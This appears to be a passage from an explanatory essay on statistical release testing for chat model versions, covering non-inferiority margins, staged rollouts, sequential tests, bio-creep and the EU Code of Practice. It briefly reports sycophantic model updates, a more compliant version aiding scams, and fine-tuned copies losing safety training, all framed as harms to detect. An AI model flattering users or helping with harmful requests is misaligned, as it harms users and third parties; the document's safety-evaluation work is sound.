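| Pass | Pass | Pass | Release. |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | Release only with the tested router, and run a new test before loosening it. Hold if the fallback is the old version. |
| Pass | Fail | Either | Hold. Temporary events may have hidden harm. Prevent them and repeat the test. |
| Fail | Pass | Either | Hold. Look for a temporary cause, such as a poor substitute model during a shortage, then repeat the test without it. |
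| Fail | Fail | Pass | Hold. The new version may be better than the old one on the rerouted messages. Consider letting it answer them, and test that product. |
| Fail | Fail | Fail | Keep the old version. |

If the targeted example's version passes the live tests, it falls in the second row, so its release needs a condition on the router. The developer can calculate that condition from the replay. The upper bound on the new version's excess was about 0.22 points. If all of that harm falls on sensitive messages, the router must catch at least 54% of them to keep the product's excess below 0.10. The developer could set the minimum at 60% and return to the old version if the catch rate drops below it.

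A failed test doesn't prove that the new version is worse. If the interval includes both zero and the margin, the test was too small to be conclusive, and a larger one may settle the question. Repeating a test until it passes raises the chance of a false pass, so the rule should also limit the number of attempts.

A developer who used only the first two results would seldom see them conflict. *Empirical Consequences of Current Recommendations for the Design and Interpretation of Noninferiority Trials* (Aberegg, Hersh and Samore, 2017) reviewed 163 trials from leading medical journals. Of the 117 comparisons with more than one analysis, such as ITT and per-protocol, only five had conflicting conclusions, and ITT was the stricter analysis in four of them. In the fifth, the new treatment passed only on ITT, and the investigators declared it non-inferior anyway. A table written before the test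 would have prevented them from choosing between the analyses afterwards.

### What a reported pass must disclose

Medical journals ask authors to follow CONSORT, a set of standards for reporting trials. Under its extension for non-inferiority trials, authors should report the margin and the reason for it, and interpret the confidence interval against that margin. But Aberegg and colleagues found no justification for the margin in 58% of the trials they reviewed, and a justification that readers could reproduce in only 25%.

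Reporting only the verdict can also hide a harmful result. In 18 of the review's 182 comparisons, the new treatment was significantly worse than the old one, but under CONSORT's scheme three of these counted as non-inferior and 15 as inconclusive. In one, antibiotics for appendicitis did worse than surgery by 27 percentage points, with an interval from 21 to 33. The formal result was "inconclusive" because the interval included the 24-point margin.

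A developer who reports that a model version passed should disclose:

- the margin, in percentage points and in people, with the reason for it and the date it was fixed
- the exact effect each test estimates, and the decision rule written before the test
- the number of users assigned to each version, and the number in each analysis
- adherence by message, conversation and user, for each group and for sensitive messages separately, with the models that answered instead
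- both harm rates and the two-sided 95% interval for every result, with a plain statement if the new version was significantly worse
- the share of rerouted messages in the replay, the reasons for leaving out the rest, and how well the replay matched live results
- the graders' error rates for each version
- the router settings and fallback model on which the pass depends
- the benefit that justifies accepting any extra harm. Aberegg and colleagues could find no stated or obvious advantage for the new treatment in 11% of trials.

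## Run the check across rollout stages and successive versions

The decision table assumes a single test with 208,000 users in each group. But few developers would give an unproven version to that many people on the first day, and each release is soon followed by another version that needs its own test. A rollout stage with too few users can miss harm, and harm can also build up over a series of versions that are each slightly worse than the last.

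### What each stage can detect

The invented chat product has 416,000 eligible users. The developer gives the new version to 1% of them, then 10%, then 50%, for 14 days each, and keeps an equal number on the old version as a control group. Each stage in the table is a separate test. A test detects harm if its whole 95% interval lies above zero.

| Share on the new version | Users per group | 95% interval (points) | Excess detected nine times in ten (points) | An equally safe version passes |
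|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,160 | ±0.43 | 0.84 | 7% |
| 10% | 41,600 | ±0.14 | 0.24 | 30% |
| 50% | 208,000 | ±0.06 | 0.10 | 90% |

An early rollout stage can reveal clear harm in time to stop a release, but it can rarely establish non-inferiority. At the 1% stage, only about 42 users of the old version receive a harmful reply. If the new version nearly doubles that number, the developer will usually find out after the new version has harmed about 35 extra people. Releasing the same version straight to half the users would have harmed about 1,750 extra. But to pass the non-inferiority test at 1%, the new version's observed harm rate would have to be about a third lower than the old one's, which an equally safe version could achieve only by luck.

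Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, describe a similar division of work at LinkedIn. They use the early stages to limit risk, and measure a change's effect at 50%, where the comparison is most precise. They also warn against waiting at a small stage for a clear result, because waiting beyond the first week adds little precision. A test on 10% of users for one week is more likely to give a significant result than a test on 5% for two weeks, though most of the colleagues they asked thought the opposite.

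LinkedIn's automatic rule for the early stages is lenient. It allows up to a 20% chance of expanding a change whose risk is above the limit, and if the data are still inconclusive after seven days, it expands the change anyway. That may suit a company that can quickly reverse a bad page design, but withdrawing a model version doesn't undo the harmful replies users have already received.

Uber's system is stricter at the last step, but still less strict than a non-inferiority test. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes how the system checks continuously for deterioration as a feature goes to, for example, 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and then 100% of users. In the paper's trials, a feature reached everyone once the system had 90% power to detect a chosen deterioration and had raised no alarm. A feature exactly that harmful could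 still reach everyone about one time in ten, compared with one in 40 for a non-inferiority test with that deterioration as its margin.

### How adherence and users change between stages

The surviving share r can change during a rollout. A new version may have enough servers for 10% of users but not for 50%, so some messages go to another model at the last stage. Suppose the new version's true excess is 0.12 points and r falls from 1 to 0.7. The average observed excess then falls from 0.12 to 0.084 points, which makes the version look safer even though it hasn't changed. The version's chance of passing the final test rises from about 0.5% to 7.5%. The developer should calculate adherence separately for each stage, and repeat the last stage if a temporary shortage affected it.

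The mix of users also changes during the rollout. Heavy users turn up first, and Xu and colleagues warn that a one-day experiment is biased towards them. The mix changes more if the developer starts with subscribers or with one country.

Pooling the stages can also make equally safe versions look different. Suppose the harm rate on both versions falls from 1.1% during the 1% stage to 1.0% during the 50% stage, perhaps because students have finished their exams. If everyone not on the new version serves as the control group, two-thirds of the old version's data come from the 1% stage, compared with only 2% of the new version's. The pooled harm rates are 1.07% and 1.00%, so the new version looks 0.06 percentage points safer, a gap of more than half the margin. Zhao and colleagues avoid this example of Simpson's paradox by keeping the two groups the same size at every stage.

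### Check often for harm, but rarely for a pass

The developer will want to look at the results before the test ends. If the new version's true excess equals the margin, a single check gives it a 2.5% chance of passing. If the developer checks 14 times at even intervals and releases the version the first time it passes, the chance rises to about 11%, because random variation could push the upper bound below the margin at any of the checks. With unlimited time and users, the version would be certain to pass eventually.

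Extra checks that can only stop a release never make a false pass more likely, but they cause false alarms. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports 100 simulated experiments in which both groups had the same version. Two standard tests, applied after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per group, raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the experiments. A test designed for repeated use raised none. The simplest safe plan is to use such a test to look for harm throughout the rollout, and to check for a pass once, at the end of the 50% stage.

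A group-sequential test lets the developer check for a pass at a few planned points by dividing the 2.5% error rate among the checks in advance. Suppose there are two checks, one after half of the 208,000 users per group and one after all of them. The common O'Brien-Fleming plan keeps nearly all of the error rate for the second check. The upper bound is then 2.96 standard errors above the observed difference at the first check and 1.97 at the second, compared with 1.96 in a test with a single check. An equally safe version has about a one-in-four chance of passing at the halfway point, and the full test needs hardly any more users than a single-check test.

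Anytime-valid tests allow a check at any moment, planned or not. They use an interval wide enough to have a 95% chance of containing the true difference at every check. The interval that Zhao and colleagues use extends on each side of the observed difference by

√[(V(V + τ)/τ) × (−2 ln α − ln(V/(V + τ)))],

where V is the squared standard error, α is 0.05, and τ is a constant that the developer chooses, ideally close to the square of the true difference. With τ = M², the interval at 208,000 users per group is ±0.094 points instead of ±0.060. An equally safe version would pass at that point only 58% of the time, and the developer would need about 376,000 users per group to raise this to 90%.

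Schultzberg (2026), in *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, reports that Spotify uses group-sequential tests almost exclusively, because they have more power when a company analyses its data in batches. Spotify also runs rollouts for changes that a team already intends to ship. In these rollouts, no measure has to improve, and the change ships if it passes every non-inferiority test.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses an anytime-valid test to compare a model's replies with a baseline model's replies to the same prompts. The test works like a series of bets that the two models differ. The stake starts at 1, and reaching 20 triggers an alarm. If the models differ by no more than a chosen tolerance, the chance of an alarm is at most 1 in 20. With the tolerance set at zero, the test detected copies of Llama 3 that had lost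 their safety training through fine-tuning. Even for the copies closest to the original, it did so almost 80% of the time. The test is suitable for detecting harm but not for approving a release, because the lack of an alarm may only mean that there were too few prompts.

### Netflix's test for stopping or approving a release

Netflix has an anytime-valid test that can do both. Lindon and colleagues built it after finding that the company's developers repeatedly applied tests that are valid only once. For the delay between pressing play and the start of a video, it works like this:

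1. The system gives the new version of the app to a random group of users, while a control group keeps the existing version.
2. As delays arrive, it updates a confidence band around the whole distribution of delays in each group. The bands are wide enough to remain valid however often anyone looks.
3. If the bands show longer delays at any point in the distribution, it alerts the developers.
4. If the upper bound on the difference between the distributions falls below a tolerance that the developers chose, the version passes.
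5. Until one of these happens, the test continues. The developers can calculate in advance the most observations it could need.

Comparing whole distributions can reveal faults that don't show up in an average, such as much longer delays for people with slow connections. In one real test, the system detected longer delays after about 65 seconds. In another, it took 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped videos from playing. Lindon and colleagues estimate that the earlier method would have needed at least 30 minutes.

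The fourth step is a non-inferiority test, but this form of the test would be very slow for harmful replies. The bands don't account for how rare harm is, so in the running example an equally safe version would need about 34 million users per group to pass at the 5% level. Netflix also learns within seconds whether a video has started, whereas the harm rate takes 14 days to measure.

### Bio-creep

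Even a version that passes a sound test may be slightly worse than the one before. This can lead to what drug researchers call bio-creep, where a slightly worse drug passes and becomes the standard, and the next drug only has to come close to that one.

Five versions that each add 0.10 points of harm would raise the invented product's harm rate from 1.0% to 1.5%. If r is 0.7 in every test, the effective margin is about 0.14 points, and the five versions could add 0.71 points in total. With a relative margin of 10%, the increases compound, so the harm rate could reach 1.61% after five versions even with perfect adherence.

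These totals are worst cases, because five versions in a row exactly at the margin would almost never all pass. Smaller increases are more likely to accumulate. Even in the larger test, with 832,000 users per group, a version that adds 0.05 points passes 90% of the time. Five such versions would all pass about 59% of the time, adding 0.25 points in total.

Li and colleagues found that rule-breaking rose between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5. Comparing each release only with the one before might have shown several smaller increases.

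### Six approval policies for medical software

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulates bio-creep in diagnostic software and compares six procedures for approving updates. The FDA had proposed letting companies update such software under procedures agreed in advance, but had not specified the procedures. In the paper's tests, an acceptable update could lose no more than 5 percentage points of sensitivity (the share of sick patients the software detects) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears), and had to improve at least one of them.

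The table gives sensitivity in three of the simulations. Specificity followed the same pattern.

| Policy | When it approves an update | Final, updates slowly decline | Final, updates rise and fall | Average, updates improve fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Never | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Blind | Always | not shown | 71.1% | 79.0% |
| Baseline | It passes against the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
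| Reset | It passes against the current version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| BAC | It passes against every approved version, with a limit on expected errors | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |
| BABR | As BAC, but the limit loosens after proven improvements | 77.7% | 79.9% | 75.7% |

In the first simulation, each update made one measure 2.5 points worse and the other 1.25 points better, and the two measures switched roles with each update. Under Reset, the software lost about 7 points on both measures over roughly nine approved updates. A developer who tests each model version only against its predecessor is following Reset.

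Baseline failed in the second simulation, where the updates improved for 15 rounds and then alternately worsened and improved. Once the software was much better than the first version, an update could be far worse than the current version and still pass.

BAC and BABR controlled bio-creep in both simulations at the cost of slower improvement. When each update was 4 points better than the current version, BAC's average sensitivity was 1.8 points lower than Reset's, because it approved good updates later. Both ended at about 80%. (The paper's text reports a final gap of 4% between BABR and Reset, but its table shows none.)

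BAC limits the number of bad approvals, not the harm they do, and allows an expected 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. Each test uses part of that allowance until it leaves the window. In another simulation, where the ranking of the versions kept changing, BAC ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for never updating. This is a concern for chat products, whose traffic also changes. Versions of a chat model are also harder to compare, because a live test needs a separate group of users for each version, whereas Feng and colleagues could run every version on the same patients.

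### Three ways to limit the total harm

A fixed reference gives much of BAC's protection with only one extra comparison. The developer tests each new version against its predecessor and also against a reference, such as the version in use at the start of the year. Five versions could then add 0.10 points in total instead of 0.50. Baseline's failure shows that the reference should change when a version proves clearly safer, but not when it is only non-inferior. Keeping an old model in service is difficult in practice, because the developer has to assign 208,000 people to a version that may lack features they want, and r will fall if many of them switch away. Once the developer retires the reference, it can compare new versions with it only offline.

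In a long-term holdout, a small group stays on one old version for months while everyone else receives several updates. If 5% of the invented product's users stay behind, the 95% interval for the total change is about ±0.14 points. That is too wide to show that the total change is below 0.10 points, but the developer would detect a rise of 0.23 points nine times in ten. Xu and colleagues recommend holdouts only when there is a clear question to answer, because most of those they saw ended without anyone learning anything. In a safety test, a holdout can also deprive people of protection, as users held back on the August 2025 version of GPT-5 would have missed the October update's better handling of distress.

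A cumulative harm budget doesn't require an old version. The developer limits the total increase in harm since a starting date, adds up the differences from successive tests, and requires the upper bound on the sum to stay below the limit. But the uncertainty also accumulates. After three releases, the interval for the total is ±0.105 points, so the upper bound could exceed a budget of 0.10 points even if every version were equally safe. The developer would need about 1.04 million users per group in each test to have a 90% chance of staying within the budget after five equally safe releases. Dividing the budget into five separate margins of 0.02 points would require 5.2 million per group.

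Zhao and colleagues tried limiting the harm from a single rollout, for example to 1,000 users who lose trips because of a feature. The system expanded each rollout as fast as the limit allowed. In tests on real data with an artificial 5% change, it raised the alarm after 44 hours on average, compared with 58 hours for the slower of two fixed schedules. But the limit resets with each feature, so it can't prevent bio-creep.

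For most developers, a budget for added harm across versions is the best starting point because it uses results they already have. They can check the total with an offline comparison against a stored reference. The budget still needs a correction for non-adherence, because with r at 0.7 the uncorrected sum would leave out 30% of the added harm.

### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The European Union has a rule for comparing a new model with an earlier one, in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), from working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake. The Code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. For each large-scale risk the chapter covers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, a company may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer"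 compared with a reference model.

A reference model has to meet three conditions:

- It went on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, or it has completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report.
- The company knows enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code presumes this for the company's own models.
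- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The Code requires all of the new model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks to be lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error", but sets no numerical tolerance. Lower scores count as safer because the benchmarks measure capabilities that could be dangerous. The company may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially raise the risk. It must not foresee any materially different way for the risk to arise, or know of any difference between the models that is likely to raise the risk materially. It must also allow a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, but the Code doesn't specify a sample size or confidence level, so two companies could draw different conclusions from the same scores.

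If the model qualifies, the company doesn't have to arrange independent external evaluations for that risk, give outside evaluators free access after release, or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company also doesn't have to update that report every six months. It still has to justify the comparison to the AI Office.

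The exemption will rarely cover a major upgrade, because a more capable successor will usually score higher on the benchmarks. It also does not replace a test of the harm rate, since a model could qualify based on its weapons and cyberattack scores while giving worse replies to people in distress.

The Code doesn't expressly settle whether a model that qualified by comparison with a reference model can become the reference for the next one. A reference model must have completed the full risk assessment, and one passage implies that a model that qualified by comparison may not have. That passage gives a company whose reference model loses its status six months to find another or to complete any parts of the assessment that it had skipped or reduced. On that reading, the newer model couldn't serve as a reference until the company had completed those parts. If the AI Office instead accepted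 the reduced assessment as complete, each successive model could be slightly riskier than the last, as long as the company still judged its risks acceptable.

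## Where the comparison with clinical trials fails

Non-inferiority tests come from clinical trials, in which patients agree to take part, doctors follow a treatment protocol, and investigators decide in advance what to measure. People who use a chat product have not agreed to a protocol. They choose what to ask and how often, and the developer may change the product while they use it. Some of these differences bias the comparison between versions, while others only limit what it applies to.

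### Participants who refuse one of the conditions

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has run two experiments that show how participants' preferences can distort a trial. The first, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), recruited 16 programmers to complete 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%.

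METR started a larger experiment in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. By then, many programmers relied on AI and did not want to risk having to work without it. Becker, Rush and colleagues concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026) that the new data were an unreliable guide to AI's current effect.

| Programmers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
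|---|---|---|
| First experiment (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second experiment, returning (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment, new (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

In a survey, 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. METR (2026) had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Some programmers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

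The withheld tasks and the unfinished tasks cause different errors. Programmers withhold tasks before random assignment, so the comparison stays fair but covers only the tasks they were willing to do without AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speed-up across all the tasks, but 12% on those that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. METR therefore probably underestimated the benefit. Programmers abandon tasks after assignment, so the tasks finished with AI may no longer be comparable to those finished without it.

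Users seldom know they are in an A/B test, so they can't withhold messages beforehand. But someone who dislikes their assigned version can take their most personal questions to another company's assistant. Suppose that nearly all harmful replies come in conversations about distress, and that a tenth of those conversations move from the new version to another company's assistant. A new version with a harm rate of 1.10%, exactly at the margin, would have a measured rate of 0.99% and look slightly safer than the old one.

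The developer can look for this by comparing how many sensitive conversations each group has, but can't recover the ones that left. A separate experiment with fixed tasks avoids the problem. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants all tried to make the same program run faster, using either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others achieved in eight. A developer could pay people to hold set conversations with each version. The comparison would be fair, but the developer would learn little from it about the questions real users bring.

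### Users who prefer the riskier version

A safety router moves dangerous messages off the version under test, but users can bring such messages to it. Someone who wants help with a scam may try several models and stay with the one that complies.

The effect on the test depends on which versions the model menu offers each group. Suppose the new version is more compliant, all its extra harm falls on the 5% of messages that ask for harmful help, and the control group can select it from the menu. If the control group sends 80% of those messages to the new version, the gap between the groups in the share of those messages that the new version answers falls to 0.2. The surviving share r is then 0.2, as low as with the router that caught 80% of sensitive messages, but here the difference shrinks because harm rises in the control group.

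Now suppose that only the new version's group can switch. People seeking harmful help stay on the new version, while everyone else sends a fifth of their messages to the old one. The new version answers 81% of its group's messages, but r is 1 because it still answers all the dangerous ones. Dividing by 0.81 to correct for non-adherence would inflate a true excess of 0.09 points to 0.11, so an acceptable version could fail the test.

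The best fix is to remove each version from the other group's menu. If users must keep some choice, the developer should log whether each switch came right after a refusal, and should not apply the same correction to all users.

Adherence can also change quickly when people are free to choose. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 in the three days before its suspension in June. Among their proposed code changes that credited a Claude model, the share crediting Fable 5 fell from 82.3% in those three days to 0.9% during the suspension, and recovered to only 26.9% in the two weeks after access returned. People who switch models also differ from those who don't. At five other model upgrades, the programmers who switched had made 23.5% of their proposals to projects where they had no formal role, compared with 11.7%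 for those who stayed. Comparing users by the model they chose would mix such differences with the effect of the model.

The suspension let Hua avoid that problem because it took the choice away from everyone at once. Hua compared the programmers with 8,908 others who had never used Fable 5 and estimated that access to it raised the share of proposals accepted within a week by 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3).

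Some people prefer a model partly because it has fewer safeguards. When OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-4o, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. They objected partly to the newer model's guardrails, which looked for signs of health problems and discouraged the kind of relationships they had formed with GPT-4o.

### Users who set their own dose

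A drug trial's protocol sets the dose, but the users of a chat product decide how many replies they receive, and the version can influence that decision. Suppose two versions are equally likely to give a harmful reply to any message, but people send 10% more messages to the new one. Its harm rate rises from 1% to about 1.1%, and it will almost certainly fail the test. The failure correctly reflects that the product harmed more people, but it doesn't mean that the replies became worse. The developer should report harmful replies per thousand messages alongside the harm rate.

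This could easily happen with a sycophantic model. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, users in A/B tests of candidate ChatGPT updates preferred one candidate's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants trusted a sycophantic model more, rated its responses higher and said they were more likely to use it again.

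OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company cares less about time spent than about whether people get what they came for. The company also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign of usefulness. Return rate may be a reasonable measure of quality, but it shouldn't count in a version's favour in a safety test. Separate OpenAI research found that extended daily use was correlated with worse outcomes for users, which doesn't show that it caused them.

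### Treatments that change during the test

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run trials of how AI affects people's performance. These researchers often had little warning when a company changed the model they were studying. One said that a model began refusing more requests while its name stayed the same. Paskov and colleagues list nine difficulties and rate only changes to the model as native to language models, with little precedent in other trials.

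If a product change during the test reaches the groups unequally, the test no longer compares the two versions the researchers intended. If the change reaches everyone equally, the comparison may still be fair, but it measures the effect of a changing product over those particular weeks.

Even a fair average over the whole test can mislead a developer who is about to release the latest configuration. Suppose the two versions are equally safe for the first seven days of a 14-day test. Then a change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that both versions receive, makes the new version worse by 0.12 points over any two-week period. The test measures an average difference of about 0.06 points, and the new version passes 25% of the time. In a full test of the configuration that users will get, it would pass about 0.5% of the time.

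An outside researcher has to ask the company for a fixed snapshot of the model. A developer testing its own product can freeze the model, system prompt, memory settings and router for 14 days. If an urgent safety fix is needed during that time, protecting users takes priority over finishing the test, so the developer should apply the fix to both groups, log the time, and restart the 14 days.

The developer also has to test the whole configuration. OpenAI often tests small training changes separately and then combines them in one update. In the sycophantic GPT-4o update, changes to the use of feedback, memory and fresher data had each looked beneficial, but OpenAI's early assessment was that the combination may have made the model sycophantic.

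Memory can also carry one version's influence into the next test. A user who spent last month on a flattering model may have stored notes that steer a new model towards flattery. Such notes will be about equally common in both groups if the developer randomises users afresh for every test, but not if it reuses the old groups.

### Harm that appears after the test

A 14-day test can't measure harm that takes three months to develop, such as growing dependence on the assistant, or harm that doesn't show up in the product's data, such as money lost on bad financial advice. A trial investigator can ask patients back to the clinic to check for later harm, while a developer can send a survey, which most users will ignore.

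Suppose that three months after assignment, 10% of users say that they have cut back on seeing friends, and the developer wants to rule out a rise of one percentage point. By the same formula as before, this takes

10.50 × 2 × 0.1 × 0.9/0.01² = 18,900 answers per group.

If one user in ten replies, the developer has to survey 189,000 people per group, nearly everyone in the running example. The kind of user who replies may also differ between the groups. A user who has become attached to the new version may be more willing to answer questions about it, or less willing to admit a problem. Paying a smaller random sample to answer would probably give better evidence than a mass mailing. The groups also have to stay on their versions for the three months, so the survey suits a long-term holdout better than a release test.

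People are also poor judges of how AI affects them, as the first METR experiment showed. In a later survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but METR gave tentative reasons to doubt estimates that large. Answers about specific events, such as whether someone has stopped taking a medicine, are more reliable than answers about whether the assistant has helped.

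### Measures chosen after the results

Product teams collect hundreds of measures and don't have to say in advance which ones will decide a release. Suppose a version is exactly at the margin on ten independent measures of harm. It has a 2.5% chance of passing on each one but a 22% chance of passing on at least one, so a team that reported only the best of the ten would approve far too many bad versions.

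Hua's study of programmers shows how much the choice of analysis can matter. In the main analysis, neither access to Fable 5 nor the five upgrades had a significant effect on accepted proposals. When Hua included every proposal and gave each programmer equal weight, Fable 5 appeared to help by 3.6 points (0.1 to 7.1). When Hua compared the upgrades only within the same programmer and project, the newer models appeared to do harm, by 1.2 points (0.02 to 2.3). A writer free to choose could have reported either of the last two findings alone. Hua reported all the results and judged them by their size and direction across the analyses.

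Acceptance of proposals was also an insensitive outcome. In a sample of 2,019 proposals, authors had approved their own work 95% of the time. About 94.5% of proposals were already accepted before the upgrades, so a better model had little room to raise the rate.

The developer can fix this by pre-registering the test, which means depositing a dated plan beforehand. The plan should specify the harm measure, the margin, the estimands and the analysis. Kim and colleagues did something close to this for their simulated ride-hailing company. Before running the simulations, they chose three questions and the statistical tests they would use to answer them. They also set the rule for choosing their method's default in advance, and that rule did not depend on which setting had the fewest safety violations.

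A developer should be able to stop a release because of an observation it did not pre-register, but should never use one to approve a version that failed its pre-registered test. In the GPT-4o case, the best evidence OpenAI had was the testers' feeling that something was wrong, which no plan would have included.

### Harm that crosses between groups

The comparison also assumes that a user's outcome doesn't depend on which version other users have. Statisticians call this the no-interference assumption. The notation Y(v), for the outcome of a user on version v, already relies on it because it leaves out everyone else's version. The assumption is reasonable for most drugs, but not for vaccines, which can protect people who never received them.

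Users of a chat product share replies with colleagues, work in the same documents and use the assistant to write to each other. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that patients in a drug trial's control group probably can't get the drug, whereas people in an AI trial can easily find another model.

Interference can hide harm completely. Suppose the new version helps people write abusive messages, and every 1,000 users on it lead to one more victim. The victims are other users of the app, spread evenly across both groups. With 208,000 users on the new version, there are 208 extra victims, about 104 in each group, so comparing how many people report abuse in each group would show no difference. If the developer then releases the version to all 416,000 users, there will be 416 extra victims.

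The ride-hailing simulation by Kim and colleagues shows how hard it is to correct for such effects. An incentive draws drivers to one zone from its neighbours, so the neighbours can lose service without receiving any treatment. The researchers built the simulation from 3.1 million New York trips across 232 zones, and limited how many trips the 46 zones with the longest waits could lose. Their method assumes that a zone is affected only by its own incentive and by the share of its immediate neighbours that have one.

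When that assumption was true, the method's safety bounds held in about 99% of runs. When the effects spread in ways the method didn't allow for, such as to zones two steps away or into the next half-hour, the bounds held in only 56% to 82% of runs. When the effects followed the flow of trips between zones, the bounds held in 13% of runs, and more than half of the plans the method approved broke the limit. A built-in check for hidden spillovers flagged only 36% of those runs. For two kinds of spillover, unsafe approvals became more common with more data.

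Kim and colleagues at least had a map of the zones. A chat company knows who shares a workspace, but not who is friends with whom. It can therefore assign whole workspaces or households to one version, so that most of the influence stays within a group. Kim and colleagues cite an Airbnb pricing experiment in which assigning clusters reduced the bias from interference. The cost is a larger test, because people in a cluster tend to have similar outcomes. The required number of users rises by a factor of

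1 + (k − 1) × ρ,

where k is the size of each cluster and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two people in it. With workspaces of 20 people and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is 1.38, and the running example needs about 287,000 users per group.

### Victims outside the product

Randomizing users in clusters doesn't help when the victim has never used the product. In this respect, the harm rate is a better measure than victims' complaints, because it counts harmful replies rather than injuries. If the new version writes an abusive message, that reply is counted against the new version no matter who receives it.

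This works only if the graders recognise harm to someone who isn't in the conversation. In the two experiments on sycophantic advice, people in a conflict became less willing to repair it after the model took their side. The drop was 28% when they imagined the conversation and 10% when they had a live one. Part of the harm falls on the other person in the conflict, while the user is pleased with the reply. The less sycophantic advice more often asked people to consider the other side. A developer could therefore have graders judge whether the reply is fair to the absent person and ignore whether the user was satisfied.

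### Consent and independent oversight

Patients in a trial usually give informed consent, an ethics committee approves the plan, and in large trials an independent committee can see the results for each group and stop the trial. Users in an A/B test may know only that the terms of service allow experiments. OpenAI did not proactively announce its April 2025 update because it expected the change to be subtle.

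The lack of consent doesn't bias the comparison, and asking for consent can create the kind of selection that damaged METR's second experiment. OpenAI's planned "alpha" phase, in which interested users try a model before launch, has this drawback because volunteers who like new models may tolerate faults that would hurt a person in distress. But statistical convenience is a weak excuse for exposing people without their consent to a version whose safety is still being tested. The best compromise is to tell users plainly that the product runs safety experiments and let them decline before assignment. The comparison then stays fair among those who remain, and the developer can report how many declined. If users can decline only after seeing their version, the groups will differ.

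Outside oversight is harder than in clinical trials because companies want to keep their tests secret. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 researchers. Sixteen agreed to speak, and only one of them worked at an AI company. Three of the 16 studies the interviewees discussed were unlikely to be published, for commercial or security reasons. If developers publish only the tests that their versions passed, readers can't tell how many attempts each pass took.

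One of the researchers suggested advisory boards of subject experts, with some readers given more detail than others. A release test could work the same way. The developer would file its plan with an outside body that keeps it confidential, and people with no stake in the launch would monitor the harm results and could stop the test. Afterwards, the body could publicly confirm that the developer had followed the plan and how many earlier tests of the same version had failed.

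### What a developer can do that a clinic cannot

In some respects, a test of model versions is much easier to run well than a drug trial. PRECISION, a very large drug trial with about 24,000 patients, lost more than a quarter of them from follow-up. A popular chat product can enrol 416,000 users within days and keep a record of every reply it gives them. Its exposure log also records which model wrote each message, whereas drug investigators often have to infer what patients took from pill counts or the patients' memories.

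Wong and colleagues recommend extending such records to every stage between choosing the users and treating them. For a chat product, the developer would log who was eligible, who was assigned to each version, whose app received the right settings, who sent a message, and who got an answer from the assigned version. If the two groups differ in size by more than chance allows when users are assigned, when their apps receive the settings or when they send a message, something has gone wrong at that stage. The developer can also use the log to decide how to word the result. Making the new version available to people who sent a message is a different treatment from answering all their messages with it, and a test may support a claim about only one of these treatments.

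Stored replies also let the developer correct some mistakes. If it changes its classifier or its definition of harm halfway through, it can regrade both groups' replies by a single standard, provided its privacy rules allowed it to keep them. An investigator who discovers after a clinical trial that the blood test was faulty may have no samples left to retest.

A developer can rerun a safety router on a stored message and have both model versions answer it. This is the largest advantage over a clinical trial, where nobody can find out what a doctor would have done with the same patient on the other drug.
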